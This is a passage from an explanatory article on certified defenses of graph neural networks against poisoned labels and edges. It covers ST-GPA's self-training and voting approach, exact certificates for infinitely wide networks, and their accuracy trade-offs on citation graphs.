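with $\alpha = 0.9$, until the scores settle or 100 rounds have passed. Papers connected to a labelled paper, directly or through others, gain a score for its class. For each class, the 50 papers with the highest scores receive that class as a pseudo-label, which in Cora-ML gives up to 350 pseudo-labels to go with the ten real ones.

A GNN then trains on the real labels and pseudo-labels. Its 50 most confident predictions for each class become further pseudo-labels, and a final GNN trains on all of these labels. Label propagation works better as the first step because it doesn't have to learn from the features, which is hard with ten labels.

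A single flipped label can produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay within one part. The attacker therefore still gains only one vote, and the bound above still holds.

To add edges, ST-GPA first trains a GNN on the few real edges in the part. It then links pairs of papers that this GNN confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph. There can be up to 20 times as many synthetic edges as there were edges in the original graph. The aim is to make the graph dense enough that the many links within classes outweigh the occasional wrong one.

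With these additions, the vote's accuracy on clean data was around 80% when Gosch and colleagues split the labels, 76% when they split the edges and 67% when they split both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the attacker's budget grew. The practical gain from splitting only the edges is modest, because a network that ignores the graph scored between 68% and 74% on the four citation graphs used, which is close to the vote's accuracy.

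The guarantees also cover small budgets compared with common attacks. When Cora-ML's labels are split into 80 parts, the guarantee ends at 40 flips, or 4.7% of the training labels. When its edges are split into 800 parts, the guarantee ends at 400 changes, almost exactly the 5% that many global attacks use. The guarantee reaches these limits only for nodes that all the GNNs classify the same way.

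The size and structure of the graph also limit these defenses. Splitting both labels and edges works on PubMed with 200 parts or more, but the smaller graphs allow only about ten parts, and the certificate then hardly protects against a single change. On synthetic graphs, ST-GPA began to help when 60% of the links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well once that share passed 70%. The label certificate can handle OGB-arXiv, but creating synthetic edges for a graph that large takes too much computation. On Cora-ML, training for the label certificate is manageable, at about 6.4 seconds per part, or nine minutes for 80 parts.

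The vote may be much more robust than its certificate shows. Gosch and colleagues used Meta-PGD to compute poisoned edges against a single GCN, then trained the 800 GNNs on the poisoned graph. The vote's accuracy hardly changed, but this attack didn't account for the vote. An adaptive attack would have to differentiate through the training of hundreds of GNNs on separate parts of the graph, and nobody has found a practical way to do this.

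### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Two other certificates analyse the training itself. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues published one for poisoned node features in 2025, and Sabanayagam and colleagues extended the approach to labels in work first released in 2024. Both assume a GNN with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to a simpler calculation based on a kernel, the network's fixed measure of how similar two examples are. This lets the certificates replace the training step with conditions that the trained model must satisfy. Zügner and colleagues had ruled out this replacement for an ordinary GCN.

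When the attacker flips labels, the bilevel problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers, so a solver can find the worst set of flips exactly. The vote's bound guarantees only that some attacks fail, and a node without a guarantee may still be safe.

This precision requires a lot of computation. According to Gosch and colleagues, the label certificate can't handle more than 100 to 200 training labels. They compared it with their own method on a two-class version of Cora-ML, which doesn't suit the vote because it has so few labels to divide. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

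| Certificate | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| Exact, infinitely wide GNN | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

The difference at 5% is far smaller than the uncertainty. At 10%, ST-GPA did slightly better even though its bound is looser, which is possible because the two certificates concern different models. Because the 32.6% figure is exact rather than a conservative bound, it shows that the infinitely wide GNN is fragile when a tenth of its few labels are wrong.

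A 2026 extension of the exact label certificate can handle image datasets, with some loss of accuracy on clean data, but its developers didn't test it on graphs. It still applies only to infinitely wide networks. For a GCN of ordinary size, a defender who wants a guarantee against poisoned labels or edges has to replace the single model with a vote among several, and even then the guarantee covers only a small attack budget on graphs with strong homophily.
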